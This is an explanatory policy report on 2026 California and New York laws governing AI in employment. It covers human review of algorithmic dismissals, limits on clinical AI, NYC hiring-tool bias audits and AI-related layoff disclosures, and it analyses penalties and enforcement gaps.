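SB 947 requires no notice until a business fires or disciplines someone, so Newsom's complaint about innocuous tools no longer applies. But the bill doesn't cover job applicants whom software screens out. They have to rely on other rules, such as the state's anti-discrimination regulations for automated hiring tools. CDF Labor Law, a law firm for employers, notes in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that those regulations have applied since October 2025.

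### "Solely" and "primarily"

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines an automated decision system broadly. It includes any process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, helps or replaces human discretion, and materially affects people. The EU's AI Act may not cover a simple rule about ratings, but this definition is more likely to, because the rule could count as "data analytics".

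An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision and must notify the employee. Neither duty applies if the output was a minor factor. The act does not define "solely" or "primarily".

Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told CalMatters that she had struggled with software that scores her empathy because she has a hoarse voice. Suppose another hospital's software gives a hoarse call handler 31 out of 100. If the score automatically triggers a dismissal letter, the hospital has relied solely on the software and broken the law. If a manager reads the score and dismisses the call handler because of it, the hospital has relied primarily on the software and needs corroboration. But if the manager already had four complaints from patients,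 the hospital may say that it dismissed the call handler because of the complaints and that the score was only consistent with them.

Employers therefore have a reason to say that they based dismissals mainly on something other than the software's output. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the SCHUFA case, and it based its decision partly on the fact that banks refused almost everyone with a low score. A California court could likewise ask how often managers keep workers the software has marked for dismissal.

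The act helps by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that it used a system to make the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam judges put Uber in a similar position, and Uber lost because it could not document its reviews. California's version has a drafting flaw. The clause starts with a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently a leftover from an earlier version, so an employer could argue that the burden does not shift in dismissals. A court would probably reject that argument, since the same sentence ends by mentioning termination.

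A more serious weakness is that employees may never find out the software was used. They normally learn about it from the notice, but the employer has to send one only if it relied primarily on the software. If the employer decides on its own that the software was secondary, it sends nothing, and the employee has no particular reason to complain.

### What counts as corroboration

The reviewer may use the data behind the software's output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", which "may include" supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. CDF Labor Law tells employers that a reviewer will need to examine these, which is sensible advice but more than the act requires.

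Checking the original data is sometimes enough to reveal a mistake. A reviewer who listens to the call handler's recordings may hear a kind person with a hoarse voice. But checking doesn't help when the data themselves are wrong. If a warehouse worker's scanner keeps losing its connection, so that half of the items never reach the log, a reviewer who opens the log to check a low productivity score will find the same incomplete record that the software used. The worker's supervisor probably knows about the scanner, but the act does not require the reviewer to ask.

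"Corroborate" is also a slightly unfortunate verb, because it can lead people to look for support and stop when they find some. The act partly corrects for this by barring the employer from using the output for the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The employer may still dismiss the person, because most employment in California is "at will", meaning that an employer can end it without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not an illegal one such as race or union activity. If corroboration fails, the hospital must put the empathy score aside, but a manager can still dismiss the call handler. The manager then has to take responsibility for the decision and can no longer cite the score if the call handler alleges discrimination.

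SB 947 requires only that the reviewer be human, and it sets no minimum time for the review. The EU's AI Act requires reviewers to have competence, training and authority, and the EU's Platform Work Directive protects reviewers from punishment for overriding the software. SB 947 has no specific protection for reviewers. It prohibits retaliation against employees who assert rights under the act or help to enforce it, but a reviewer who refused to corroborate a score would have to argue that this covers them.

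### The notice and the union waiver

Employees must get the notice when they learn of the decision. It must be a separate document, in plain language, that states that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, whom to contact, and that retaliation is illegal. Employees can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their data that the system used, with other people's identities removed.

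This is much less than an app driver in Estonia can expect. The employer does not have to give reasons, explain how the system weighed the data, or review the decision again. The warehouse worker might learn that the system used "items scanned per hour" without finding out the target rate.

But the notice may do more good by giving employers a reason to carry out the review than by informing employees. An employer that skipped the review must either omit the notice, which is a violation, or falsely state in writing that someone corroborated the output, which few personnel managers will want to sign.

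A union contract can replace the act if the contract waives it "in clear and unambiguous terms", sets pay and working conditions, and protects employees from algorithmic management. The act doesn't define that last phrase, so a weak clause might be enough. But the act applies unless the union agrees to waive it, which gives the union leverage to ask for better terms. The act also makes an exception for aircraft development and defense work where federal rules or contracts require an automated system.

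### Who can take an employer to court

Employees can complain to the Labor Commissioner, but the act does not give them a right to sue. The commissioner can investigate, issue citations and go to court, and so can public prosecutors. Earlier versions let workers sue for damages, but legislators deleted that right before the final vote. Some summaries still list it, including the one GovBuddy prints above the statute. The act still allows punitive damages and attorney's fees, but only in cases that the commissioner or a prosecutor brings.

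California's Private Attorneys General Act may offer a way around this. It lets employees sue on the state's behalf for certain civil penalties under the Labor Code, which now includes SB 947, although most of the money goes to the state. SB 947 neither authorizes nor bars such suits, and courts have not ruled on the question because the law is not yet in operation. Without such suits, enforcement depends on the commissioner's office, which was already struggling in 2024, when the state auditor found that it often took two years or more to resolve wage claims.

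### What a $500 penalty is worth

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose that a proper review takes a personnel manager three hours at $80 an hour, or $240. An employer that cares only about the penalty compares that certain cost with the chance *p* of being caught times $500. Reviewing pays if

500*p* > 240

which means that *p* must exceed 48 percent. No labor inspectorate catches anything like half of all violations, so on these figures the penalty alone gives the employer no reason to comply. Doubling it by counting the missing notice as a second violation only lowers the threshold to 24 percent.

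SB 947 does not mention reinstatement or back pay, but CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the commissioner's remedies. This is probably based on an existing complaint procedure that the act borrows, under which the commissioner can order an employer to rehire someone and pay lost wages. That procedure mainly deals with retaliation, and it is unclear whether the commissioner could use it to reinstate someone who was fired because nobody checked a score.

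Assume that it would, and that the employee earned $1,000 a week and spent 26 weeks out of work. Back pay is then $26,000. The commissioner would not award it in every case, because many of the employees would have lost their jobs even after a careful review. If *q* is the share of detected violations that lead to back pay, reviewing pays when

*p* > 240 / (500 + 26,000*q*)

| Consequence of being caught | Chance of detection above which a review pays |
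|---|---|
| $500 penalty only | 48% |
| Penalty, plus back pay in 1 case in 20 | 13% |
| Penalty, plus back pay in 1 case in 5 | 4.2% |
| Penalty, plus back pay in every case | 0.9% |

Back pay is the stronger deterrent, but it may still be too weak. If only 2 percent of violations are discovered and one in five of those leads to back pay, skipping the review costs the employer an average of $114, less than half the cost of doing it.

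A review can also pay for itself without any penalty. If replacing an employee costs $5,000 and one review in 20 prevents a mistaken dismissal, each review saves $250 on average, slightly more than it costs. The act therefore matters most when employees are cheap to replace or employers trust their software too much to expect mistakes. In those cases, the $500 penalty looks far too low, unless prosecutors regularly seek punitive damages.

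### Keeping clinical tasks for licensed people

SB 947 provides a check on decisions about workers, while AB 1979 prevents clinics and hospitals from giving AI certain tasks that the law reserves for licensed people. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, whose wording changed substantially between March and July 2026.

| Version | Main rule |
|---|---|
| March 19 | No AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment |
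| April 23 | No clinical decision based "solely" on software, and a licensed professional must use independent judgment when approving one based on its output |
| July 2 | Reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can still use independent judgment, and a ban on AI performing licensed tasks independently |

The March wording, which Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) summarizes, was very broad. A hospital might have had to switch off an alert that warns a nurse about a possible infection, because the alert contributes to an activity that requires judgment. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) lists earlier diagnoses and better access to care in remote areas among AI's possible benefits, which such broad wording could have limited.

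The April version, described in California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), allowed such tools but required a professional to review and approve decisions based on them. By July the bill protected only the *ability* to exercise judgment, much as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do. A doctor who can reject the software's advice but never does would comply with the July wording, though the April version would at least have required that doctor to consider each decision.

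The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), keeps the "reasonable steps" wording and adds two firmer rules. A clinic may not use AI to "independently perform" a clinical task that legally requires a license, or to direct or instruct unlicensed staff in performing one. The second rule addresses the danger in Acemoglu and colleagues' aircraft mechanics example. A California clinic cannot give a medical assistant a headset and have software talk them through tasks that require a nurse's license, unless the assistant is a trainee in a supervised program.

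The law applies the existing boundaries of medical licensing to machines without reserving any new tasks for humans, so it does not cover reminders, appointment booking or routine messages. The word "independently" is hard to apply. If software reads a scan and a doctor approves the result two seconds later, the clinic will say that the doctor made the diagnosis. The statute does not specify how much the doctor has to do, so it has the same gap as a law that merely requires a human in the loop.

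Enforcement is weaker still. The clinic or hospital owes the duty, but the section mainly sets out consequences for other cases. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the rules, and a licensing board can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practicing without a license. The section names no penalty for a hospital that fails to take "reasonable steps", although other agencies keep their existing powers. Neither patients nor nurses get a right to sue.

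The Medical Board of California stayed neutral on the July version, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and social workers, supported that version in its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

### Teachers, lawyers and therapists

A 2024 California law, AB 2370, already requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications, so a college cannot list a chatbot as the teacher. The law does not limit how many students one instructor may have while software answers their questions and marks their essays. It therefore protects teachers from being replaced better than it protects their role from being diminished.

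SB 947 protects teachers in another way, because it counts school districts, community college districts and the California State University as employers. From July 2027, a school that wants to dismiss a teacher mainly because software rated their lessons poorly will need somebody to corroborate the rating. The law covers the University of California only if its regents agree. Newsom also signed a law that requires public colleges and universities to create AI training for students, faculty and staff, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The training may help teachers keep their skills, but it does not reserve any work for them.

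The same announcement describes a law under which lawyers may use AI but may not "fully" delegate their central tasks to it, such as writing a brief or deciding what legal advice to give. "Fully" has the same weakness as "solely", because a lawyer who changes two sentences of a machine-written brief can claim not to have delegated all of it. Courts have an advantage over most regulators here, however, because a judge and an opponent read the brief and may discover an invented precedent within days.

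Illinois went further than California in restricting AI in therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, including over the internet. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and, with some conditions, notes, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions by itself. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, 20 times California's penalty for an improper dismissal.

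The Illinois law applies to clinics and to companies that sell chatbots directly to the public. AB 1979's ban covers only health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices, so it doesn't apply to a company that offers medical advice through an app, though the company could still break another law, such as the one against practicing medicine without a license. AB 1979 does require companies that sell health chatbots to comply with California's medical privacy law. The Illinois law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials, which gives a company some reason to call its product a wellness coach.

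California nearly adopted its own mental health rule. SB 903 would have let software score a questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. Newsom vetoed it as too broad, objecting in part that professionals would have to approve routine screening results directly, as the kidney specialist Azra Bihorac explains in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). His objection is reasonable if the questionnaire only decides who gets an earlier appointment, but less convincing if a low score means that nobody calls back.

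### Blaming the nurse who did not override

When the law reserves a decision for a human, others involved can shift blame to the person who made it. Suppose software rates a hospital patient as unlikely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A busy nurse accepts the rating, and the patient dies. If the family sues, the software's developer can say that the tool only gave advice and that the nurse should have overridden it.

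California law already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a health worker's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause". A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal link between the developer's or hospital's own fault and the harm.

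The bill would not have made them automatically liable, since they could still have shown that the nurse shared the fault, that the software did not cause the death, or that they had clearly warned the hospital about the software's limits. The change would probably have mattered most for developers, because a hospital is usually already liable for its nurses' negligence.

Families may be able to defeat this defense without the bill. A later mistake generally breaks the legal link only if it was not reasonably foreseeable, and given the experiments on automation bias, a failure to override looks very foreseeable. But the family would have to pay experts to explain this to a jury, and a developer with more money could fight over it for years.

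AB 2575 would also have prohibited employers from punishing health workers "based solely" on their decision to override the software or to rely on it. A hospital could still have required workers to meet professional standards and follow its written procedures, unless a procedure required them to accept the software's output. Workers could have complained to the Labor Commissioner. The word "solely" would have limited this protection too, because a hospital that wanted to punish a nurse for such a decision could usually have found a second reason, such as lateness.

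Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of his veto message, he objected that the Labor Commissioner would end up deciding questions about clinical standards outside the office's expertise. The bill's drafters had anticipated this and added that the commissioner did not have to rule on whether a worker met those standards. That only partly answers his objection, because if a hospital says it suspended a nurse for a dangerous override and the nurse says it was retaliation, the commissioner can hardly choose between them without forming a view about the danger.

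However, the objection concerns only the part on retaliation. According to Nonalgorithmic, the message does not discuss the liability provision, which would have left the decisions to ordinary courts. Newsom could have asked the legislature for a separate bill on liability, and his stated reason would not count against one.

### What hospitals and doctors objected to

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* lists the California Medical Association, the California Hospital Association and the California Chamber of Commerce among the bill's opponents. The medical association may have opposed a bill protecting doctors' judgment because many doctors run practices that choose and deploy software, and so might have been defendants.

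In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the coalition argued that the bill would give health workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without supervision, and that employers would then risk liability whenever they corrected a clinician's bad decision. The experiments give this objection some support, since reviewers overturned good advice as well as bad. If a sepsis alert is usually right and one nurse keeps dismissing it, patients need the hospital to step in.

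The coalition wrote on August 18, and legislators amended the bill three times in the next ten days. The final version explicitly preserved the duty to follow hospital procedures and let the commissioner consider other reasons for a suspension. This addressed much of the objection, though perhaps not enough to satisfy a hospital's lawyers.

The coalition also objected to the paperwork, which it expected to fall hardest on hospitals that serve poor patients, since compliance costs about the same for a small hospital as for a large one. It won this point. The June version, in LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026), would have let health workers demand an inventory of the decision tools in use, with each tool's intended patients, known risks and test results, but the final bill did not include that right. This was a loss, because nurses can judge much better when to override a tool if they know which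 patients it was not designed for.

The California Hospital Association objected to AB 1979 mainly because it did not distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces one. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), dated June 24, the association warned that predictive alerts and automatic summaries were built so deeply into patient records that hospitals could not remove them safely. The July 2 version of the bill largely makes that distinction. The association also argued that licensing boards already protect professional judgment. That is harder to accept as a reason to do nothing, because boards discipline individuals, while hospital managers buy the software and set staffing levels.

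The unions answered that nurses are "the last line of defense" for patients and catch errors every day. In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, National Nurses United also accuses hospital companies of wanting machines to overrule nurses and wanting nurses to keep quiet about it. After the veto, the union said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that Newsom had given hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. That goes somewhat too far, because a hospital that punished overrides would find it hard to show that it took reasonable steps to protect independent judgment, as AB 1979 requires. But a punished nurse would have to persuade an agency to act.

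The division over SB 947 was more familiar. The Chamber of Commerce led the opponents, and the supporters included unions and the advocacy group TechEquity Action, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947*. Employers now face new duties on top of existing discrimination and privacy rules. For a company that already documents its dismissals properly, the extra work is mostly a notice and a record of who checked what.

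### Who pays for a reserved task

Economists have long suspected that licensing protects license holders from competition. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, found that licensing raised prices by 3 to 16 percent, and that stricter rules improved quality in only 2 of the 12 studies it reviewed. Those figures are about human competitors, but a law that keeps AI out of a task keeps prices up in the same way, by limiting who can supply it.

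The unions are partly open about this interest. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, said that AB 2575 would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". In the same statement, she also raised a concern unrelated to wages, that the tools have no license and no oath to do no harm. A patient injured by a nurse can complain to a board that may end the nurse's career. There is no comparable penalty for software, and because AB 2575 was vetoed, its maker can still try to blame the nurse.

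The strength of the cost objection depends on how well the machine does the task alone. Since 2018, American regulators have allowed a program to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist interpreting them, so ordinary clinics can test patients who would otherwise never see an eye doctor. Under AB 1979, a Californian clinic now has to ask whether that program "independently" performs a task that needs a license, or whether the doctor who ordered the test is in charge. If the program is acting independently, some patients will lose a test that works, and no specialist will be available to do it instead.

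A licensing board could sensibly resolve that case by publishing an interpretation. But AB 1979 has no procedure for allowing machines to take over a task once there is proof that they can do it safely. Unless a board or court reads "independently" narrowly, the legislature would have to change the licensing law, and license holders would probably oppose the change.

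## New York's disclosure laws for hiring tools and layoffs

Under California's SB 947, employers will have to make a disclosure only if they themselves judge that they relied "primarily" on software to dismiss someone. New York has already tried disclosure on similar terms. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to publish bias audits of some hiring software, but few have published one. Since March 2025, the state has asked companies planning mass layoffs whether automation contributed, and in the first year none said it had.

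### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software. The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring or promotion. A program that ranks resumes may qualify, but one that only schedules interviews does not.

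An employer must have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias before using it and every year after, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree. A candidate who objects to the tool may therefore have to apply elsewhere.

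Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. If it means one tool, an employer that ignores the law for a year risks at most $547,500. The law gives job seekers no right to sue and places no duties on the companies that sell the software, although those companies often hold the data an auditor needs.

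The city's rules also define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. Suppose two retailers use the same program to score applicants. The first weights the score at 40 percent and the interview and references at 30 percent each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score and the interview at 35 percent each and the references at 30 percent, so it needs no audit because the score does not outweigh the interview. Applicants cannot see these weights, and many recruiters probably never write any down.

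### How auditors calculate an impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race, and each combination of the two. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool selects. Its impact ratio, according to AI Audits USA, is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For a tool that gives scores, auditors instead use the share of each group that scores above the median.

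The table shows part of an audit for a hypothetical employer.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 87 | 29% | 0.97 |
| Black men | 150 | 42 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 100 | 21 | 21% | 0.70 |
| Native American women | 15 | 2 | 13% | 0.44 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. The ratio for Black women here is well below 0.8. An audit that analyzed sex and race separately would not have shown this, because the ratio is 0.90 for all women and 0.85 for all Black applicants.

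The Native American women have the lowest ratio, but the employer is allowed to leave them out because they make up less than 2 percent of the data. This exception has a good statistical reason, since selecting just one more of them would have raised their ratio from 0.44 to 0.67. But it also gives the smallest groups the least protection. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers left out a fifth of the ratios for this reason, and most of those were for Indigenous people.

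Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The hypothetical employer can publish its 0.70 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit does not test whether the tool picks good workers or treats older or disabled applicants fairly. An employer may also pool its data with other employers that use the same software, so the published ratio may mostly describe people who applied elsewhere.

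### Null compliance

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. *Null Compliance* reports that the students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than jobs in warehouses or shops.

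The students found no audit for about 95 percent of these employers, but that does not show that those employers broke the law. An employer may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or may have hidden its audit well. Notices can also go out by email after someone applies, and the students did not submit applications. The study calls this null compliance, meaning that an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell a violator from an exempt employer. Finding 18 audits would be consistent with full compliance if only 18 of the 391 employers used covered tools, and with 10 percent compliance if 180 did.

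Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, emailed the employers for the researchers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York City, so the law changed at least one company's behavior.

The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule, but auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools, perhaps most, fail that rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. A volunteer-run tracker later listed 25 companies that had published audits, two of which had removed them, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring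 Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.

An employer that publishes a low ratio gives a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence, while one that publishes nothing risks a fine only if the city finds out that its tool is covered. Employers therefore have a reason to publish good results and withhold bad ones. *Null Compliance* cannot prove that employers reasoned this way, but if the auditors are right about the market, it is hard to think of a better explanation for so few low ratios.

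### What the Comptroller's auditors found

The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The city received two complaints about hiring tools in those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had testified that it received few complaints and promised to continue an "education-first" approach.

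The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were behaving well. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. One caller was advised to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even a perfect hotline would not have helped much, because applicants rarely know why a company rejected them.

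The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data behind the audit and the way the company had posted it. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could show how many other employers should have published one but hadn't.

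The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised better routing of complaints and more technical help with reviewing audits. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, the two steps that would have done the most about null compliance. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows it and the city rarely does it. Either way, the department could review those 32 companies without waiting for a complaint about each one.

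Enforcement has had more money and political support since Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026. His commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has more staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use before the department asks. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy relies heavily on enforcing existing laws.

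New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on how such tools affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create an office to receive complaints about AI, though Hoodline notes that the office could only recommend penalties. These changes should worry an employer that has posted a defective audit more than one that has posted nothing, because the latter can still claim that the tool's score never outweighed the interview.

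### New York State's checkbox

Companies planning a mass layoff in New York must give the state and their workers advance notice, known as a WARN notice after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. According to SHRM, an association of personnel managers, the rule covers employers with at least 50 full-time employees and can apply to a layoff of as few as 25 people. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labor department to collect data on AI's role in layoffs. Since March of that year, the form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology.

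The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year and that none ticked the box. This has at least three possible explanations.

Employers may be hiding AI's role in layoffs. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* notes that a company may damage its reputation by admitting that it replaced people with software. Yet employers elsewhere do cite AI in public. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts. In New York, none of 160 companies answered yes, so the true rate of yes answers is unlikely to exceed about 2 percent. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough. Challenger counts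 jobs rather than companies, a few large employers may account for many of the cuts, and New York's first year fell mostly in 2025, when employers blamed AI much less often. Executives may also exaggerate AI's role to investors, who like to hear about a plan for efficiency, while ticking the box on New York's form brings no such reward.

**AI may not have caused the layoffs.** Economists quoted by Briefly say companies can take decades to reorganize around a new technology, so it may directly cause few layoffs. In California, a tracker of unemployment claims has not yet shown a general jump among workers in AI-exposed occupations, according to KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly*. This would explain a few yes answers better than none, because New York's form asks only whether automation contributed to the layoffs.

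**The question is too vague.** When Hochul announced the plan, the employment law firm Littler complained that it gave no guidance on how to present the information or how the state would use it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thinks that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A company that bought a chatbot in spring and closed a call center in autumn may not know what to answer, and its lawyers will probably tell it to leave the box empty.

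The second explanation probably accounts for most of the empty boxes, and the other two probably explain why none are ticked. But no one can confirm this from the form, because an empty box looks the same whether the employer is lying, confused or telling the truth. A state inspector could learn more by comparing the notices with what the same companies told their shareholders.

New York legislators have tried to get better information from employers. A bill from January 2026, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would write AI disclosure into the layoff statute itself. In June, both houses passed a different measure, the AI Labor Information Act, which would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its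 sponsors were still asking Hochul to sign it in late August, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). A yearly report would show job losses that happen without a layoff.

### California's SB 951

California's SB 951, which Newsom signed with the other labor bills on September 30, 2026, asks employers for much more detail than New York does. It applies when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the employer must then put the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of its layoff notice. It must also state:

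- how many of the layoffs are substantially due to the technology, in which occupations and at which locations;
- which of the workers' job functions the technology will take over;
- what category or type of technology it is.

The state's Employment Development Department will publish summaries of these notices and a statewide total each quarter. The act doesn't set a starting date. Giella gives July 2027, while KQED gives January 1, 2027, when most California laws from 2026 take effect.

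The detail would let outsiders check an employer's account. If an insurer reports that software will take over sorting claims, its former claims handlers can tell a reporter or a union whether that is true. But the employer supplies these facts only if it concedes that AI was a substantial cause. If it decides that AI was a minor cause, it files an ordinary notice, and the state learns less than it would from an unchecked box on New York's form, which at least implies that the employer answered no.

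Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* points out that SB 951 also leaves the older layoff law's thresholds and penalties unchanged. That law covers workplaces with at least 75 people and layoffs of at least 50 people within 30 days, and it allows a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to give notice. An employer that sent its notice on time but left out the part about AI might argue that it had still given notice.

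Much of the displacement may never reach these thresholds. An insurer with 200 claims handlers, a fifth of whom leave each year, could buy software and stop replacing those who leave. After three years it would have about 102 handlers, and 98 jobs would have disappeared without a layoff. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that earlier versions of the bill would have required an employer to notify the state when it permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Legislators replaced that duty with a one-time report, due by January 2028, which may recommend such a notice.

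They also removed the parts that would have helped displaced workers most directly. The first version required 90 days' warning instead of 60, started at 25 workers, and gave displaced workers the first chance to bid for other jobs with the employer. Employers that gave no notice would have owed workers back pay, and the workers could have sued. The final act produces information that California State Assembly staff had described as missing, but it gives a claims handler who receives the new notice no extra time, money or priority for another job.

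### The federal bills

A national count would avoid the problem of each state asking a different question. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) on November 5. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. The sponsors also want to know which workers are retraining and what new jobs AI creates, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2025). That would improve on the state forms, which record only losses.

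The Senate sent the bill to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. It had not become law by early December and will expire if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts it among six bills on AI and the labor market that members introduced in the year to March 2026. If a federal form asks employers to identify "AI-related" layoffs, they could leave that box blank as often as they do on New York's form.

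### Who decides, and what an outsider can see

These laws differ in subject and detail, but they all let the employer make the first decision about whether it has something to disclose.

| Rule | What triggers disclosure | What an outsider sees if the employer decides it does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | A score that decides alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrules people | Nothing |
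| New York's layoff question | Automation "contributed" to the layoffs | A layoff notice with an empty box |
| SB 951 | AI caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part" | An ordinary layoff notice |

Almost any law leaves some decisions like this to employers, because a regulator cannot visit every personnel office. The problem arises when employers decide privately, apply a vague test and leave no record. A city could instead require every large employer to file a short statement listing any software that scores or ranks applicants, or declaring that it uses none. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself, and if an employer falsely declared that it used none, an inspector would have a specific claim to disprove. The city could also ask software companies for lists of their New York customers, if it had the legal power to do so.

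Other states have made partial progress. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI in covered employment decisions without telling employees, however little the AI influences the decision. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Illinois has postponed the detailed rules on how to give notice. Connecticut will require notices about hiring tools from October 2027, but only if the output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, which again raises the problem of employers judging privately whether the requirement applies. Since October 2026, Connecticut has also required employers to disclose whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change.

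Employers object to the burden of such rules. Littler described New York's question as another addition to an already complex notice, and the California Farm Bureau complained of "compliance burdens and legal risk" in SB 947 in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026). A checkbox costs almost nothing, but a yearly independent audit is expensive for a small firm, and a universal declaration would burden many employers that have nothing to report. Newsom vetoed SB 7 partly for that reason. Limiting the declaration to large employers would remove most of the burden.

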